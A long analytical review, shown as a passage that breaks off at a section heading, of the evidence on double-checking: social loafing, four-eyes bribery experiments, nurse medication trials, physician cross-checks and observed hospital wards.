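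The evidence for this is fairly weak. The reported p-value of 0.029 appears to come from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about 0.07. The researchers also advertised the two conditions as separate studies, one on human–robot collaboration and one on visual inspection, and students chose which one to join. The groups could therefore have differed before the experiment began.

The students may also have missed defects for a reason other than loafing. In visual search, people are more likely to miss a target when targets are rare, even when working alone, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. Students without the robot found about 20 defects in every quarter of the session. Students with the robot had no unmarked defects to find in the first three quarters and five in the last. They may have become worse at noticing defects because they had seen so few unmarked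 ones, however motivated they were. Any good first checker creates the same problem by leaving few errors for her colleague to see.

Planting errors could help with this. Airport scanners insert fake threats into the X-ray images of bags, so the staff who search the images see targets more often. A bank or hospital that planted errors would also learn how many each person catches. It could then give people individual feedback, which restored the benefit of a second person in Cymek's 2018 experiments.

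The students in the robot group were still useful. Assuming they left the robot's correct marks in place, they and the robot together found about 94 of the 96 defects (98%), compared with 95% for the robot alone and about 80% for students working alone. A second checker can therefore improve the final result even if she does worse than she would alone.

| Experiment | Measure | Alone | With a partner | Pair |
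|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant monitoring, 2016 | Chambers fully checked | 78% | 59% | 87% |
| Image search, blinded | Targets found | 40% | 50% (first), 46% (second) | 71% |
| Image search, non-blinded | Last nine targets found | 36% | 44% (first), 34% (second) | 67% |
| Circuit boards after a robot | Five unmarked defects found | 85% | 66% | n/a |

### How the bribery game works

The participants in these experiments had no reason to let an error through. Rules that require two approvals are also meant to stop people who have one, on the theory that two officials are harder to bribe than one. Schikora (2011), in *Bringing the Four-Eyes-Principle to the Lab*, tested this theory with 192 participants in Munich.

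In the simplest version of the game, one participant plays a firm and another plays an official, and each starts the round with 12 units of money. A round has up to three steps:

1. The firm offers a bribe of between 0 and 12 units. The experimenter triples it, to reflect the idea that money is worth more to a poorly paid official than to a rich firm.
2. The official rejects or accepts the bribe. If she rejects it, she keeps only the original amount, and the rest goes to the public.
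3. If she accepts, she keeps the tripled amount and decides whether to do the firm its favour. The favour costs her 4 units, earns the firm 16 and costs the public 24. If she does nothing, the public loses only 4.

Suppose the firm offers 5 units. If the official accepts and delivers the favour, she and the firm both finish with 23. If she keeps the bribe and does nothing, she finishes with 27 and the firm with 7. An official who cared only about money and expected to play once would never deliver, and a firm that foresaw this would never offer a bribe. Corruption therefore depends on trust. Schikora had the same people play together for ten rounds so that trust could develop. The public's losses were real money, taken from the earnings of other participants or, in some sessions, from a donation to Doctors Without Borders.

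Schikora introduced the four-eyes principle by replacing the single official with two. Each official chose privately. If they disagreed, they saw each other's choice and chose again. If they still disagreed, they could chat by text for a minute. If they could not agree after that, the honest option prevailed, so either official could block a corrupt deal by refusing to agree to it.

### Two officials were easier to corrupt

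With one official, 25% of the possible deals ended in a corrupt favour. With two officials, 47% did when each received the full bribe, and 42% did when they had to split it. If each of the two had independently been willing to grant the favour 25% of the time, both would have agreed in only about 6% of cases.

Schikora's records of the officials' choices show that the veto failed because objectors often gave in. When each official received the full bribe, both chose corruption at the outset in 24% of cases, and they disagreed in 32%. If every objector had held out, the corruption rate would have been 24%, almost the same as with a single official. But 73% of the disagreements ended in a corrupt deal, compared with 53% when the officials split the bribe.

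This accounts for the whole increase in a narrow sense, but individuals also behaved differently in pairs. About 40% of the initial choices made in pairs favoured corruption, compared with 25% among officials who decided alone. Some of that difference may reflect what partners had agreed in earlier rounds, since they stayed together for all ten.

The chat messages suggest how objectors changed their minds. Schikora sorted 132 statements by content and found that only 12% mentioned the harm to others, while 56% argued for making the most money over the remaining rounds, for example by keeping the firm's trust. When someone did mention the harm, a remark about profit followed in the same conversation more than three-quarters of the time, and 82% of those conversations ended in a corrupt deal.

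Pairs in Schikora's game were also shrewder than single officials. They tended to refuse small bribes and reward large ones, which encouraged firms to offer more. Institutions adopt the four-eyes principle partly in the hope that two people will reason better than one. The pairs apparently did reason better, but they used that reasoning to make more money from bribes.

Frank, Li and colleagues (2015), in *Group Decision Making in a Corruption Experiment*, found a similar pattern in Germany and China. In both countries, groups were more corrupt than individuals, whether offering or taking bribes, except that German women were less corrupt in groups. In Germany, all-male groups were the most corrupt and all-female groups the most honest, but in China mixed groups were more corrupt than single-sex groups. The 504 participants were all students (Li, Bühren and Frank, 2015, *Converted data*).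 The general increase in corruption among groups is more credible than the differences by sex, which could easily be due to chance because there were so many subgroups to compare.

### Why other experiments disagree

Two later experiments found that the four-eyes principle can reduce corruption. Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch (2019), in *Do two bribe less than one?*, required two people at the firm to agree before offering a bribe to a single official. This reduced bribes over repeated rounds but made no difference in a single round. Fan, Ying and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Intermediaries Affect the Effectiveness of the Four-Eyes-Principle?*, found that the principle reduced corruption by making the outcome less certain. The benefit disappeared when they added an intermediary who knew the lowest bribe an official would accept.

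These experiments differ in whether the people who had to agree could talk to each other. Schikora's officials could, as could the groups of three in Frank and colleagues' experiment, but Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's bribers could not. Horten (2018) noticed this difference and tested its effect directly in *The Effect of Communication on the Usefulness of the Four-Eyes Principle*. Her experiment always had two officials, either of whom could block the bribe. In half of the conditions they decided without contact, and in the other half they first had 30 seconds to chat.

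Communication barely changed how willing each official was to take a bribe. Officials accepted 50% of the bribes they were offered without it and 52% with it. But the share of bribes that both officials accepted rose from 25% to 41%, because they made the same choice 79% of the time instead of 50%. The formula for two nurses who miss the same errors applies here too. Without communication, the correlation between the officials' choices was about zero, so a second official halved the number of successful bribes. With communication, the correlation was a little under 0.6, and a second official reduced the number by only about a fifth.

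This is the clearest explanation available for the disagreement, but the evidence for it is weak. Horten's experiment was a student project with 177 participants, whom she paid in snacks and drinks. The harm to society was one blank sheet of paper torn up for every successful bribe. Her statistical test also appears to treat the 178 bribes as independent, although each person made several decisions, so the result is less certain than its p-value of 0.025 implies. Firms also offered bribes less often when officials could chat, which offset part of the effect.

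Communication can't be the only explanation, because Schikora's objectors did more than coordinate. Most of them gave in after seeing their partner's choice. Playing ten rounds with the same partner probably encouraged this, since an official who gave in could expect to profit from the firm's trust in later rounds. Horten reshuffled her groups every round, which removed most of that incentive.

Repetition alone doesn't predict the result either. It was associated with more corruption in Schikora's experiment and less in Bodenschatz and Irlenbusch's. This may be because what people learn from repetition depends on the setting. Two officials who can talk may learn that they can rely on each other and on the firm, while two bribers who can't talk may learn that the official sometimes takes the money and does nothing. One disappointed briber is then enough to stop the next payment. No experiment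 here varied both communication and repetition, so this explanation is a guess.

Fan and colleagues' intermediary fits the same explanation. A briber who faces two strangers doesn't know what either will accept, or whether one will refuse after the other has agreed. Anything that removes this uncertainty makes the deal safer for him, whether it is a chat between the officials, ten rounds of experience or an intermediary who knows their price. The four-eyes principle seems to protect against bribery as long as the people involved can't be confident that the others will go along.

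This also qualifies the case for letting a committee talk before it votes. Coughlan's argument that discussion fixes the problem with unanimous juries works best when jurors want the same correct verdict and use the discussion to share evidence. The officials in Schikora's experiment used it to talk each other out of their objections. An institution worried about collusion could have each approver record a decision before any discussion and give a written reason for changing it. The institution would keep some of the benefit of discussion and learn how often objectors give in.

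### How much carries over to real institutions

Most participants in both lines of research were students or other young adults, who spent between half an hour and two hours on an unfamiliar task. Participants in the Berlin experiments typically received 15 or 20 euros or course credit, and Schikora's earned 14.37 euros on average. No participant risked losing a professional licence, injuring a patient or going to prison.

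Laboratory experiments could overstate or understate how much people loaf when they share a task. A nurse who knows that a tenfold overdose could kill a child has a far stronger reason to look carefully than a student searching for the letter E. But participants in a laboratory usually assume that someone is studying their behaviour, and expecting to be evaluated reduces loafing. Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch therefore suspect that loafing is greater in real life than in the laboratory. A nurse also has years, rather than 48 minutes, to learn that her colleagues are nearly always right. Real errors can also be much rarer than planted ones. A tenth of Cymek's images contained a target, whereas radiologists who screen for breast cancer find three to five cancers in every 1,000 cases.

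Those radiologists offer a partial test with professionals, because in many places two of them read the same mammogram. Results vary across the studies Cymek reviews. Some found slightly more cancers with two readers, one found no difference, and another found more cancers but so many false alarms that they outweighed the gain. One study compared blinded with non-blinded reading and found that blinded reading detected marginally more cancers but produced slightly more false alarms. None measured how hard each radiologist looked, so they can't show whether loafing kept the gains modest.

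The bribery experiments are further from the institutions they are meant to represent. Schikora's instructions never mentioned corruption, and he replaced the risk of punishment with a fixed cost of 4 units, or 20 euro cents. His officials could not report each other. Most importantly, both profited from the same bribe, so the second official had as much reason to approve the deal as the first. A bank can choose a second approver who earns nothing from the transaction, works in another department and would be rewarded for exposing a fraud. Schikora's results are weak evidence of how such a person would behave.

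The results apply more to approvers who share a bonus pool or a sales target, since their arrangement resembles his game. Unlike his participants, real colleagues can also choose their accomplices, talk whenever they like and build up trust over years. A junior employee may find it much harder to refuse her manager than an anonymous student finds it to refuse another student. The rates of 25% and 47% are unlikely to hold outside the laboratory. It is more plausible that a veto will often fail if the person who holds it would lose money by using it and has to justify herself to a colleague who wants the deal.

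## Randomised trials of double-checking

Only a few randomised trials have compared nurses checking medicines alone and in pairs. The most informative is a simulation that Westbrook and her colleagues published in March 2026. She describes it as the first to test whether error detection improves when the two checks are independent.

### Nurses alone and in pairs

The researchers recruited 82 nurses from two children's hospitals and ran 41 two-hour simulations, with two nurses in each. The nurses gave sets of medicines in which the researchers had planted errors. One nurse checked some sets alone, while for others both nurses separately checked the "five rights" (patient, drug, dose, route and time). The researchers randomised the order of the two conditions and the sets of medicines, so that neither method would benefit from easier medicines or from the practice nurses had gained by the second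 condition. The nurses gave 1,160 doses and had 640 chances to detect an error.

| Nurses | Errors found alone | Errors found in pairs | Adjusted ratio, pairs to alone (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 66.3% | 77.7% | 1.11 (1.01 to 1.21) |
| Less than five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 0.98 (0.86 to 1.11) |
| More experienced | 63.2% | 82.5% | 1.26 (1.11 to 1.44) |

Pairs had an 11% higher detection rate than nurses working alone, but the number of missed errors is what matters to patients. Pairs missed a third fewer, or about a fifth fewer if the adjusted ratio is closer to the truth. They also took about five minutes longer over each set of medicines (confidence interval 2.1 to 7.8 minutes).

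Experienced nurses accounted for all of the improvement. The result for early-career nurses is compatible with anything from a 14% loss to an 11% gain. This difference is harder to dismiss than most subgroup differences, which often turn out to be chance. By a rough calculation that treats the two groups as independent, chance would produce a gap this large (0.98 for early-career nurses and 1.26 for experienced nurses) less than 1% of the time. A second trial would still be useful, particularly because the five-year cutoff between the groups is fairly arbitrary.

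Westbrook reports that early-career nurses working alone found significantly more errors than experienced nurses working alone. Experienced nurses therefore had more room to improve, but early-career nurses still missed 27% of the errors on their own, so a competent partner should have helped them too.

### Which nurse eased off

To test for social loafing, the researchers compared how many errors nurses found when checking alone with how many they found as the first checker in a pair. Early-career nurses' detection rate was 26% higher when they checked alone. Westbrook also writes that nurses in general were 10% less likely to detect planted errors when working in pairs. This figure presumably describes the first checker's own performance, since it would contradict the trial's main result if it described the pair's.

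The first checker's lower detection rate explains only a small part of the early-career result. If these nurses found 73% of errors alone, and this was 26% higher than their rate as first checkers, they found about 58% as first checkers, while the pairs found 67%. Out of every 100 errors, then, the first nurse missed 42 and the second caught only 9 of those. If the second nurse had caught 73% of them, as early-career nurses did when working alone, the pair would have found 89% of all errors, even though the first nurse found fewer than she would have alone.

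This calculation is rough, because it combines adjusted and unadjusted figures and the confidence intervals are wide. But it suggests that most of the loss came from the second nurse, whom the loafing measure doesn't cover. She may have made less effort because a colleague had already checked. The errors that reached her may also have been hard ones that she would have missed when working alone. Or she may have noticed an error and kept quiet. Koyama and colleagues mention an earlier simulation in which observers saw junior nurses fail to correct senior ones. A hospital would need to know which of these happened, because individual feedback might reduce loafing but wouldn't make a dose calculation easier.

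Loafing may not explain the first checker's lapse either. In Cymek's experiments on checking in sequence, people who went first didn't cut back on their checking. Nurses rarely perform truly independent checks on wards, so following this unfamiliar procedure in front of a colleague could have distracted the first checker.

### Whether the result counts against a universal rule

The researchers conclude that independent double-checking may be unsuitable as a universal safety strategy, because its benefits are inconsistent, it takes time, and it is susceptible to social loafing. Social loafing shouldn't count separately from the inconsistent benefits. Any loafing reduced the number of errors that pairs found, so the 77.7% figure already includes its effect, and pairs still did better than single nurses.

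The time double-checking takes is a better reason to limit it. Suppose a typical set contains four medicines, and one dose in five has an error. If a second nurse is as useful on the ward as in the simulation, she will catch one extra error for every 11 to 17 sets, depending on whether one uses the raw or the adjusted result. That takes 55 to 85 extra minutes per error. If only 1 to 4% of errors cause harm, preventing one injury takes roughly 23 to 140 hours, and nurses could probably do more good with that time. But if the drug is dangerous enough that one error in five causes harm, preventing one injury takes between five and seven hours.

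This supports checking selectively, which the main defenders of double-checking also recommend. ISMP advises against requiring independent checks for all high-alert medicines or all vulnerable patients, and says a few well-placed checks will be more effective than many. The two sides still disagree about how many checks to keep.

Taken at face value, the difference between experienced and early-career nurses implies that hospitals should have experienced nurses check in pairs and the newest nurses check alone, a policy that would be hard to justify to patients' parents. For a hospital that had to choose one rule for all nurses and cared only about detecting errors, this evidence favours requiring independent double checks.

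The researchers suggest strengthening single-checking instead. That may well be better value, but the trial didn't test it. It also didn't compare single checks with primed double checks, which are far more common on wards, so it can't show whether hospitals would lose anything by dropping those. Westbrook's best practical argument is that the nurses overwhelmingly said independent double checks weren't feasible on a busy ward. If they are right, few hospitals could reproduce the result for pairs.

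*Safe Administration of Medicines Intervention (SAM-I)* (2026) is a protocol by British researchers for a planned feasibility study of reducing unnecessary double-checking in hospitals. Feasibility studies mostly show whether staff accept a change and whether a larger trial would be practical, so this one is unlikely to settle whether fewer checks lead to more errors.

### Older trials with nurses

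*Double checking the administration of medicines* (Alsulami, Conroy and Choonara, 2012) describes a trial in an Australian geriatric unit, published in 1992. One ward had two nurses give medicines for 23 weeks and then switched to one nurse for another 23. A second ward did the reverse, and a third used two nurses throughout. The trial covered only non-restricted medicines that patients swallowed, inhaled or had applied to the skin. The researchers counted 319 errors in 129,234 doses. The error rate was 2.12 per 1,000 doses with two nurses and 2.98 with one.

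The error rate was 29% lower with two nurses, but the second nurse prevented less than one recorded error per 1,000 doses. Using one nurse saved 17.1 hours of nursing time per 1,000 doses, so the second check took about 20 hours for each recorded error it prevented. The true figure was probably lower, because the study relied partly on incident reports and must have missed many errors. But these were everyday medicines, and it wasn't clear that patients benefited from the second check.

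The 1992 analysis also treated each dose as independent, although the same nurses gave many of them. In the later insulin trial that Koyama and colleagues review, covering 5,238 injections, double-checking appeared to reduce the odds of an error by 28%. When the researchers accounted for which nurse gave each injection, the estimate shrank to 15%, with a confidence interval from a 41% reduction to a 21% increase. The 1992 result might weaken in the same way. Neither trial measured how well nurses followed the double-checking procedure, so both tested a rule requiring two nurses rather than any particular way of checking.

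In *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*, Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) randomised 43 pairs of emergency and intensive-care nurses to give a simulated patient either insulin, which hospital policy required two nurses to check, or the sedative midazolam, which only one nurse had to check. They planted a wrong dose and a wrong vial in both groups' tasks.

Seven of the 21 insulin pairs (33%) noticed the wrong dose, compared with two of the 22 midazolam pairs (9%). All of the insulin pairs noticed the wrong vial, compared with 54% of the midazolam pairs. A nurse can spot a wrong vial by reading the label, but to spot a wrong dose she has to work out the right dose for the patient's weight. The second check was more reliable for the easier error, and two-thirds of the pairs who double-checked missed the harder one.

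The perfect score for the wrong vial is weak evidence. The odds ratio is 19.9, with a confidence interval from 1.0 to 408.5. These figures match a comparison of 11 out of 11 pairs with 7 out of 13, so the result probably rests on only 24 pairs. Evidence this thin can be read either way. Koyama and colleagues count the trial as finding no significant association, while *Published Review of Independent Double Checks Shouldn’t Dissuade Providers From Using Them*, an article in the patient-safety magazine PSQH, counts it in favour of double-checking.

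It is also hard to separate the effect of the second nurse from that of the drug. If two nurses each notice an error 9% of the time, at least one of them will notice it at most 18% of the time, and only if they never both notice it. The insulin pairs noticed the error 33% of the time. Chance could explain the difference, but nurses may also be more careful with insulin whatever the policy, or may look harder when someone asks them to check. Four of the 22 midazolam pairs double-checked anyway, which would have made the groups more alike.

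Among the pairs who double-checked, those who checked independently found both errors more often than those who primed each other. This is encouraging for independent checks, but the researchers randomised the drug rather than the method of checking, so more careful nurses may have been more likely to check independently.

A smaller simulation at a British children's hospital produced the most favourable result. Twenty-one nurses each prepared medicines alone and with a partner, and the researchers planted problems such as prescribing errors and drugs that the patient should not have. Nurses found 49 of 76 problems (64%) alone and 37 of 42 (88%) in pairs, in about the same time. If two nurses each miss 36% of problems independently, they should together miss 13%. These pairs missed 12%, so their misses show no sign of the correlation that the 2026 trial implies. But the pairs missed only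 five problems, and two or three more misses would have suggested some correlation.

### Doctors who talk through their cases

A checker can tell from the label whether a vial is wrong, but emergency doctors more often have to make judgements, such as which diagnosis to pursue and whether a patient can safely go home. *Effect of Systematic Physician Cross-checking on Reducing Adverse Events* (2018) reports a trial of second opinions on such judgements in six French emergency departments. Each department spent ten days with normal care and ten days with cross-checking, in random order.

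During the cross-checking period, doctors met in pairs three times a day. Each doctor briefly presented her current patients to a colleague, covering the main findings, test results, treatment so far and plan. The colleague then gave feedback, but the treating doctor didn't need his approval to go ahead.

Reviewers searched the records of 1,680 patients for errors that had harmed the patient or could have, without knowing which period each patient came from. They found such errors in 90 of 840 patients (10.7%) with normal care and 54 of 840 (6.4%) with cross-checking. This is a reduction of 40% (confidence interval 12% to 59%), or one fewer patient with such an error for every 24 treated.

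Most of the reduction was in near misses (errors that could have caused harm but didn't), which fell from about 5.7% of patients to 3.0%. Preventable events that did cause harm fell from about 4.1% to 2.9%, but the confidence interval runs from a 57% reduction to an 18% increase, so the effect on harm is uncertain. The trial still came closer to measuring harm than the trials with nurses did.

By ISMP's standards, the doctors were checking the wrong way. The second doctor heard the first doctor's diagnosis and plan before forming his own view, which made it a primed check. Priming may matter less when the likely mistake is an omission. If the first doctor forgets to consider a blood clot, her description of the patient doesn't mislead her colleague about clots, and he may ask about them. He also needs the facts before he can say much about the case. But if she misreads an X-ray and reports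 it as normal, he will probably miss the problem too unless he looks at the X-ray himself.

Explaining a case aloud may have been enough to make the first doctor notice what she had left out, even if the second doctor's advice made little difference. To test this, the researchers would have needed a group of doctors who presented their cases to someone without medical training. They did plan to have a research technician in the department during both periods, so that doctors would feel observed in both. But it was only in the cross-checking period that someone sought the doctors out every few hours and asked them to account for each patient.

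The technician also arranged the pairs, which probably made the checks more regular. In a department without a technician, doctors might skip them on busy days.

### Extracting the same data twice

Researchers who combine the results of many trials have to copy numbers out of each paper, and often ask two people to do it. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Tang, Wang and colleagues tested how much this helps. They randomised 100 participants to extract data on side effects from either ten drug trials or ten trials of other treatments. Participants then switched to the other kind, and a round of cross-checking followed.

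Before cross-checking, 65% of the extractions from drug trials and 60% of those from other trials contained errors. Cross-checking reduced these shares by about a third, to 45% and 40%.

The randomisation determined which kind of trial each participant worked on. Everyone's data was cross-checked, so the effect of the second person can only be estimated by comparing the data before and after cross-checking. Spreadsheet errors don't correct themselves, so the improvement came from cross-checking. But a single extractor given the same extra time might have caught some of her own mistakes, so part of the benefit may come from the second look itself, whoever does it.

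If two people each get 65% of extractions wrong independently, both will be wrong on 42% of them. The observed figure of 45% is close to this. A second person could in principle bring the rate below 42%, because when two people make different mistakes in the same extraction, comparing their numbers should reveal both. The errors that survived were presumably ones that both people made, or that they noticed but resolved wrongly. A confusingly written paper could cause either.

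The results for the two kinds of trial fit this explanation. Data from drug trials were harder to extract correctly before cross-checking, and by almost the same margin afterwards (odds ratios of 1.29 and 1.27). Tang and colleagues suggest using a third extractor. If the third removed the same share of the remaining errors as the second did, about 31% of the extractions from drug trials would still be wrong. Clearer reporting in the original papers might help more.

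*Frequency of data extraction errors and methods to increase data extraction quality* summarises an older comparison of two ways to double-check data extracted from 30 trials. Two people working independently made fewer errors than one person whose work a second person verified, with a reported difference of 21.7%. The independent method took 49 minutes longer on average. But when researchers combined the data in six meta-analyses, neither method produced results significantly different from the reference data.

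### What planted errors and observers change

Researchers who plant errors decide how hard those errors are to find. ISMP cites a study in which pharmacy staff caught 95% of the errors planted in medication carts and sample orders. In *Opioid Room of Horrors*, only 55% of participants noticed the patient's documented allergy, and 63% noticed an expired drug. Physicians were better at spotting the allergy and nurses at checking the expiry date, which is a reason to pair people with different training.

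Small changes in the task can affect detection more than adding a second person. In a Canadian simulation that Alsulami and colleagues review, ten nurses checked chemotherapy pumps using an old checklist and a new one that told them to verify the patient's identity. They caught 3 of 20 wrong-patient errors with the old checklist and 16 of 20 with the new one. Adding this item improved detection of that error by 65 percentage points, compared with 11 points for adding a second nurse in the 2026 trial. A detection rate of 77.7% therefore can't be applied to a ward with different errors. The comparison between pairs and single nurses is more useful because both faced the same kinds of error.

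Planted errors are also more common than errors on real wards. The 2026 trial had more than one chance to detect an error for every two doses, at least twice the usual estimate for wards. Because of the low-prevalence effect, both single nurses and pairs would probably detect a smaller share of errors on a ward, but it is hard to say whether the gap between them would widen or narrow. It could widen because the first nurse would leave more errors for her partner to catch. If she catches 90% of errors, her partner can add at most 10 percentage points, but if she catches 40%, an equally good and fully independent partner would add 24. The gap could narrow because the partner also has more reason to stop looking when errors are rare.

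In another respect, planted errors may make the second nurse look less useful than she is. Neither nurse made the planted error, so the first nurse is checking someone else's mistake. On a ward, many errors are the first nurse's own. If she has drawn up 2 ml of morphine because she wrongly believes that is the right amount, she is unlikely to notice the error when she rechecks the syringe. ISMP notes that practitioners are better at detecting other people's errors than their own. The British simulation counted the nurses' own preparation and administration errors separately, and recorded four when they worked alone and one when they worked in pairs. Five errors are too few to show much, but a larger trial could count them in the same way.

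Being watched probably makes nurses more careful, whether they work alone or in pairs. If it also reduces loafing, as expecting feedback did in the Berlin experiments, a second nurse would add less on an ordinary, unobserved night shift than in the 2026 trial.

Trials on real wards have the same difficulty. Koyama and colleagues note that error rates fell significantly in all three wards during the 1992 trial. One of those wards had switched from two nurses to one halfway through, so a second nurse can't have caused its improvement. The staff may have become more careful because they knew about the study, or less willing to report their errors.

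## Double-checking observed on hospital wards

Simulations measure only how many planted errors nurses catch. To measure how many errors reach patients on an ordinary shift, researchers have to follow nurses on their rounds and compare what each patient received with what the doctor ordered. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (Westbrook, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports a study of this kind from a 340-bed children's hospital in Sydney.

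### Following nurses on nine wards

Between April and September 2016, seven observers with nursing or pharmacy qualifications watched 298 nurses, more than 95% of the nursing staff on nine wards, give 5,140 doses to 1,523 children. The observers recorded what each nurse gave and how any second nurse checked it, but they couldn't see the children's medication charts. A reviewer then compared each dose with the chart, without knowing whether anyone had double-checked it. Unlike in older studies, the error count didn't depend on nurses noticing and reporting their own errors, and the reviewer couldn't judge double-checked doses more leniently.

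Hospital policy required an independent double check for 3,563 of the doses. The policy was unusually explicit, with a flow chart and a rule against nurses sharing details of the medicine before or during the check.

| What nurses did when the policy required a double check | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent double check | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed double check | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete check or none | 231 | 6.5% |

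Anyone counting signatures would have put adherence above 90%, although nurses followed the rule as written for one dose in a hundred.

The second nurse's check made little visible difference to errors. The reviewer found at least one error in 40.5% of the double-checked doses and 42.4% of the others. After adjusting for 13 characteristics of the patients, nurses and circumstances, the researchers estimated an odds ratio of 0.89 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), where a figure below 1 favours double-checking. The odds ratio for the potential severity of errors was 0.86 (0.65 to 1.15).

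These error rates are about twice the usual estimate of 20 to 25%, probably in part because the researchers counted departures from manufacturers' instructions and hospital policies as well as from the doctor's order. The reviewer thought fewer than a third of the doses with errors could have caused moderate or serious harm. If everyone on a ward prepares a drug contrary to the instructions, a second nurse will see nothing wrong with it. Counting such errors could hide some benefit of double-checking in catching wrong doses.

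The data are less decisive than the researchers' conclusion that primed double-checking gave no additional benefit over single-checking. If 42.4% of doses have an error without a double check, the confidence interval implies an error rate between about 32% and 47% with a primed one. The second nurse could therefore be preventing almost a quarter of the erroneous doses, or none. Independent pairs in the 2026 simulation missed between a fifth and a third fewer errors than single nurses, so the ward data are compatible with primed checks doing nearly as well.

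The estimate is imprecise because nurses skipped few of the required checks, leaving only 231 doses in the comparison group. Up to 104 of those had an incomplete double check, in which a second nurse did at least part of the check. Including them would tend to make the two groups look more alike.

### Why the study can't test independent checks

The researchers had only 36 independent checks, too few to analyse separately, so they combined them with the primed ones. If 40% of those 36 doses would otherwise have had an error, that is about 14 doses. A check that prevented a fifth of those errors would have reduced the number to about 11, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

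By a rough calculation, detecting a fall from 40% to 32% would take about 560 doses with an independent check and 560 without. If nurses check independently only 1% of the time, observers would have to watch some 56,000 doses to see 560 independent checks. The only practical way to test independent checks on a ward is therefore to persuade nurses to do them more often.

The study also can't show how much priming matters, because observers classed a check as primed if one nurse gave the other information at any step. That includes a nurse who mentioned the drug's name while her colleague recalculated the dose from the chart, and a nurse who announced the answer and got a nod. The overall result would average the two, even if the first kind of check worked well and the second hardly at all.

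### Why optional checks looked better

The policy left 1,577 doses to the nurse's discretion, mostly medicines that seemed less dangerous, such as vitamins, creams and oral antibiotics. Nurses asked for a second check on 416 of them (26%), and only seven of those checks were independent. This time double-checking was associated with fewer errors, with 29 per 100 double-checked doses compared with 37 per 100 of the others. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.71 (0.54 to 0.95) for errors and 0.75 (0.57 to 0.99) for their potential severity.

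The study gives better evidence that checks help when nurses choose to do them than when a rule requires them, but it doesn't establish a difference between the two. The confidence intervals for 0.71 and 0.89 overlap heavily. By a rough calculation, if both kinds of check worked equally well, chance would still produce a gap at least this large about 30% of the time.

It also doesn't establish that the optional checks caused the improvement. Nurses were more likely to ask for one when they weren't multitasking, had less than two years' experience, or were using paper charts. The analysis adjusted for these differences, but couldn't account for things the observers didn't see, such as how conscientious a nurse was. A careful nurse with time to spare may both ask for a check and make fewer errors, in which case the check will look effective even if her colleague notices nothing. The true benefit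 could also be larger than it looks if nurses ask for checks on the doses they find hardest, because those doses would have had more errors than average without a check.

A check may work better when a nurse has used her judgement to ask for it. If she asks because a dose looks wrong to her, she gives her colleague a specific question and a reason to look closely, both of which are missing from the twentieth routine check of the day.

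Any errors the optional double checks prevented seem to have been mostly minor dose errors. Double-checked doses had about 12 fewer dose errors per 100 than single-checked ones (17.3 compared with 29.0), but only about 8 fewer errors in total, so other kinds of error must have been more common among them. Before adjustment, the share of doses with a potentially moderate or serious error was also slightly higher with a double check (7.5% compared with 6.6%).

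If the benefit is real, it is also evidence for primed checks, since nearly all the optional checks were primed. To separate selection from judgement, researchers could randomise whole wards to allow or forbid optional checks and compare all doses on those wards, including the ones nobody wanted to check.

### What the second nurse's time costs

The observers timed 803 checks. Each took the second nurse an average of 6.4 minutes (7.9 for intravenous medicines and 5.5 for the rest), not counting the time the first nurse spent looking for the second. The hospital gave about 1,800 doses a day, 69% of which required a double check, so the second nurses spent about 133 hours a day checking, or almost 17 eight-hour shifts. Westbrook and colleagues put the cost at A$7,344 a day, or about A$2.7 million a year, and describe these figures as broad indications only.

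In her 2026 article, Westbrook instead puts the cost at about 300 hours a day and A$4.5 million a year for a children's hospital with more than 3,000 administrations a day. She cites the 2021 paper for these figures, but they don't appear in it. The 2021 paper is the better source because it shows its calculation.

The Sydney checks took about 107 hours per 1,000 doses, compared with 17 hours in the 1992 trial on geriatric wards. A child's dose often has to be calculated from the child's weight, which may explain part of the difference.

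The study leaves uncertain how many errors double-checking prevents, and therefore whether it is worth the time. If the odds ratio of 0.89 were exactly right, 36 checks would prevent one erroneous dose and take nearly four hours of the second nurse's time. At the most favourable end of the confidence interval, preventing one would take ten checks and about an hour. Perhaps 1 to 4% of administration errors cause harm, so even in the most favourable case, preventing one injury would take between 27 and 107 hours of nursing time. As with the simulation, that is probably justified only for the more dangerous drugs.

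### A children's unit that dropped the rule

Konwinski, Steenland and colleagues (2024) studied a 24-bed pediatric intensive care unit before and after it stopped requiring independent double checks for high-risk medicines and switched to single checks. They reviewed 37,968 administrations of those medicines to 4,417 patients over 40 months. Westbrook cites their paper, *Evaluating independent double checks in the pediatric intensive care unit*, in her case for ending mandatory checks.

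After the switch from double-checking to single-checking, there was no significant change in the rate of reported medication events (p = 0.49), deaths (p = 0.88) or length of stay (p = 0.48). A double check took an average of 9.7 minutes and a single check 1.94, so the switch saved about 129 hours per 1,000 doses. The share of nurses who favoured single-checking rose from 59% during the double-checking phase to 94% by the end of the study.

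The time saving is convincing, but the safety result is much weaker than one would expect from 37,968 doses, because the researchers counted only events that staff reported. Their confidence interval of 0.02% to 0.08% appears to be for the rate of reported events, which would mean 8 to 30 reports in more than three years. The observers in Sydney found about 72 errors per 100 doses when a double check was mandatory. The two hospitals and their definitions of an error differ, but not by enough to explain a gap of roughly a thousandfold, so almost all errors must go unreported.

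With so few reports, the unit could easily have missed a real change. For example, if staff would normally have reported ten errors in each phase and dropping the second check increased errors by half, they would have reported 15 in the second phase. A difference that size is well within the range of chance.

More data wouldn't solve a further problem, which is that staff can report only the errors they notice, and the second nurse is one of the people who notice them. When a hospital removes the second check, errors may rise while reports stay level or even fall. The opposite could happen if a new policy makes everyone more alert to mistakes and readier to report them. Reported events are therefore a poor way to measure the effect of any change that affects who is looking for errors.

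Deaths and length of stay don't depend on reporting, but medication errors affect them only weakly. Most children who die in intensive care die of their illnesses, and a few extra errors among thousands of doses would barely change the number of deaths. The study is good evidence that dropping the rule didn't cause a disaster, but it can't show that the error rate stayed the same. The unit also compared two periods rather than randomising patients, so other changes over the 40 months could have hidden an effect.

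An outpatient cancer centre in Singapore made a similar change. Its staff had come to see double-checking as a ritual, and an attempt to reinforce independent checks had failed. Westbrook and colleagues write that reported errors fell from between six and eight a year to four, but they rightly say that it is difficult to conclude much from this.

### The reviews and the reply

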